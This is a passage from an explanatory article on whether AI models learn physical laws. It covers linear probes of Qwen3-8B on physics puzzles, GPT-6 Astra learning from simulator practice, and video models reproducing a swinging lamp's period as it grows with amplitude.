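| Alteration | Solution that uses the bounce | Solution with a direct flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success | Success |
| Remove the black ball | Failure | Success |
| Shrink the red ball | Success | Failure |

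The same alteration can therefore matter in one scene and not in another. In a preliminary study, Chandra and colleagues trained linear probes to predict such outcomes from the activations of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The probes beat chance on three puzzles, but only when the analysis accounted for the strategy behind each known solution.

Mixing the strategies can hide information in the model. Suppose half of the solutions use the bounce. Removing the black ball then causes failure in half of the scenes, and a linear probe may find no pattern even if the model represents both the black ball and the strategy. The outcome depends on the combination of the two, which a linear probe can't calculate.

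Accounting for the strategy creates a different problem, because the strategy can reveal the answer. Anyone told that the green ball has to bounce off the black one can predict that removing the black one will cause failure. The probes are evidence about Qwen only if they predict better than a guess based on the strategy alone.

Interphyre also shows that knowing a law doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. GPT-6 Astra can state Newton's laws, but it almost never solved the two hardest puzzles without practice. Chandra and colleagues then let it experiment in the simulator and gave it written lessons from earlier attempts. With its parameters unchanged, it solved 100% of new scenes for one puzzle and 76% for the other. Where a ball lands depends on exact positions and contacts, which the model could learn more about by trying than by reasoning from general principles.

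### Judging a law by its effects

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* counts a law as learned if a network's predictions obey it in new cases, "whatever its form inside the model". The researchers trained six video models to predict how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training loss measured only the error in the video and contained no equations of motion.

In one test, the researchers intervened halfway through a video by halving the shaking, stopping it or switching it to a different pattern. A model called Wan correctly predicted the change in the lamp's motion in 60 of 63 cases. Four other models were correct in between 53 and 63 cases, and the weakest was correct in 27.

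Another test looked for a subtle feature of real pendulums. In the simplest theory, a swing takes the same time whatever its size. In fact, the period grows with the starting angle θ (in radians) as

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. A swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the lamp's squared displacement in training, so a model could have ignored it and still scored well. Yet five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion.

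Most models could not do so from a single image. Given only the first frame of a lamp released from 60°, a model called Hunyuan left it hanging motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing with the right period. Hunyuan's mistake was in working out the lamp's state from the single image, though that test alone would suggest it had not learned how a pendulum moves. Wan usually worked out the state correctly, and it was the only model to reproduce the longer period from one frame.
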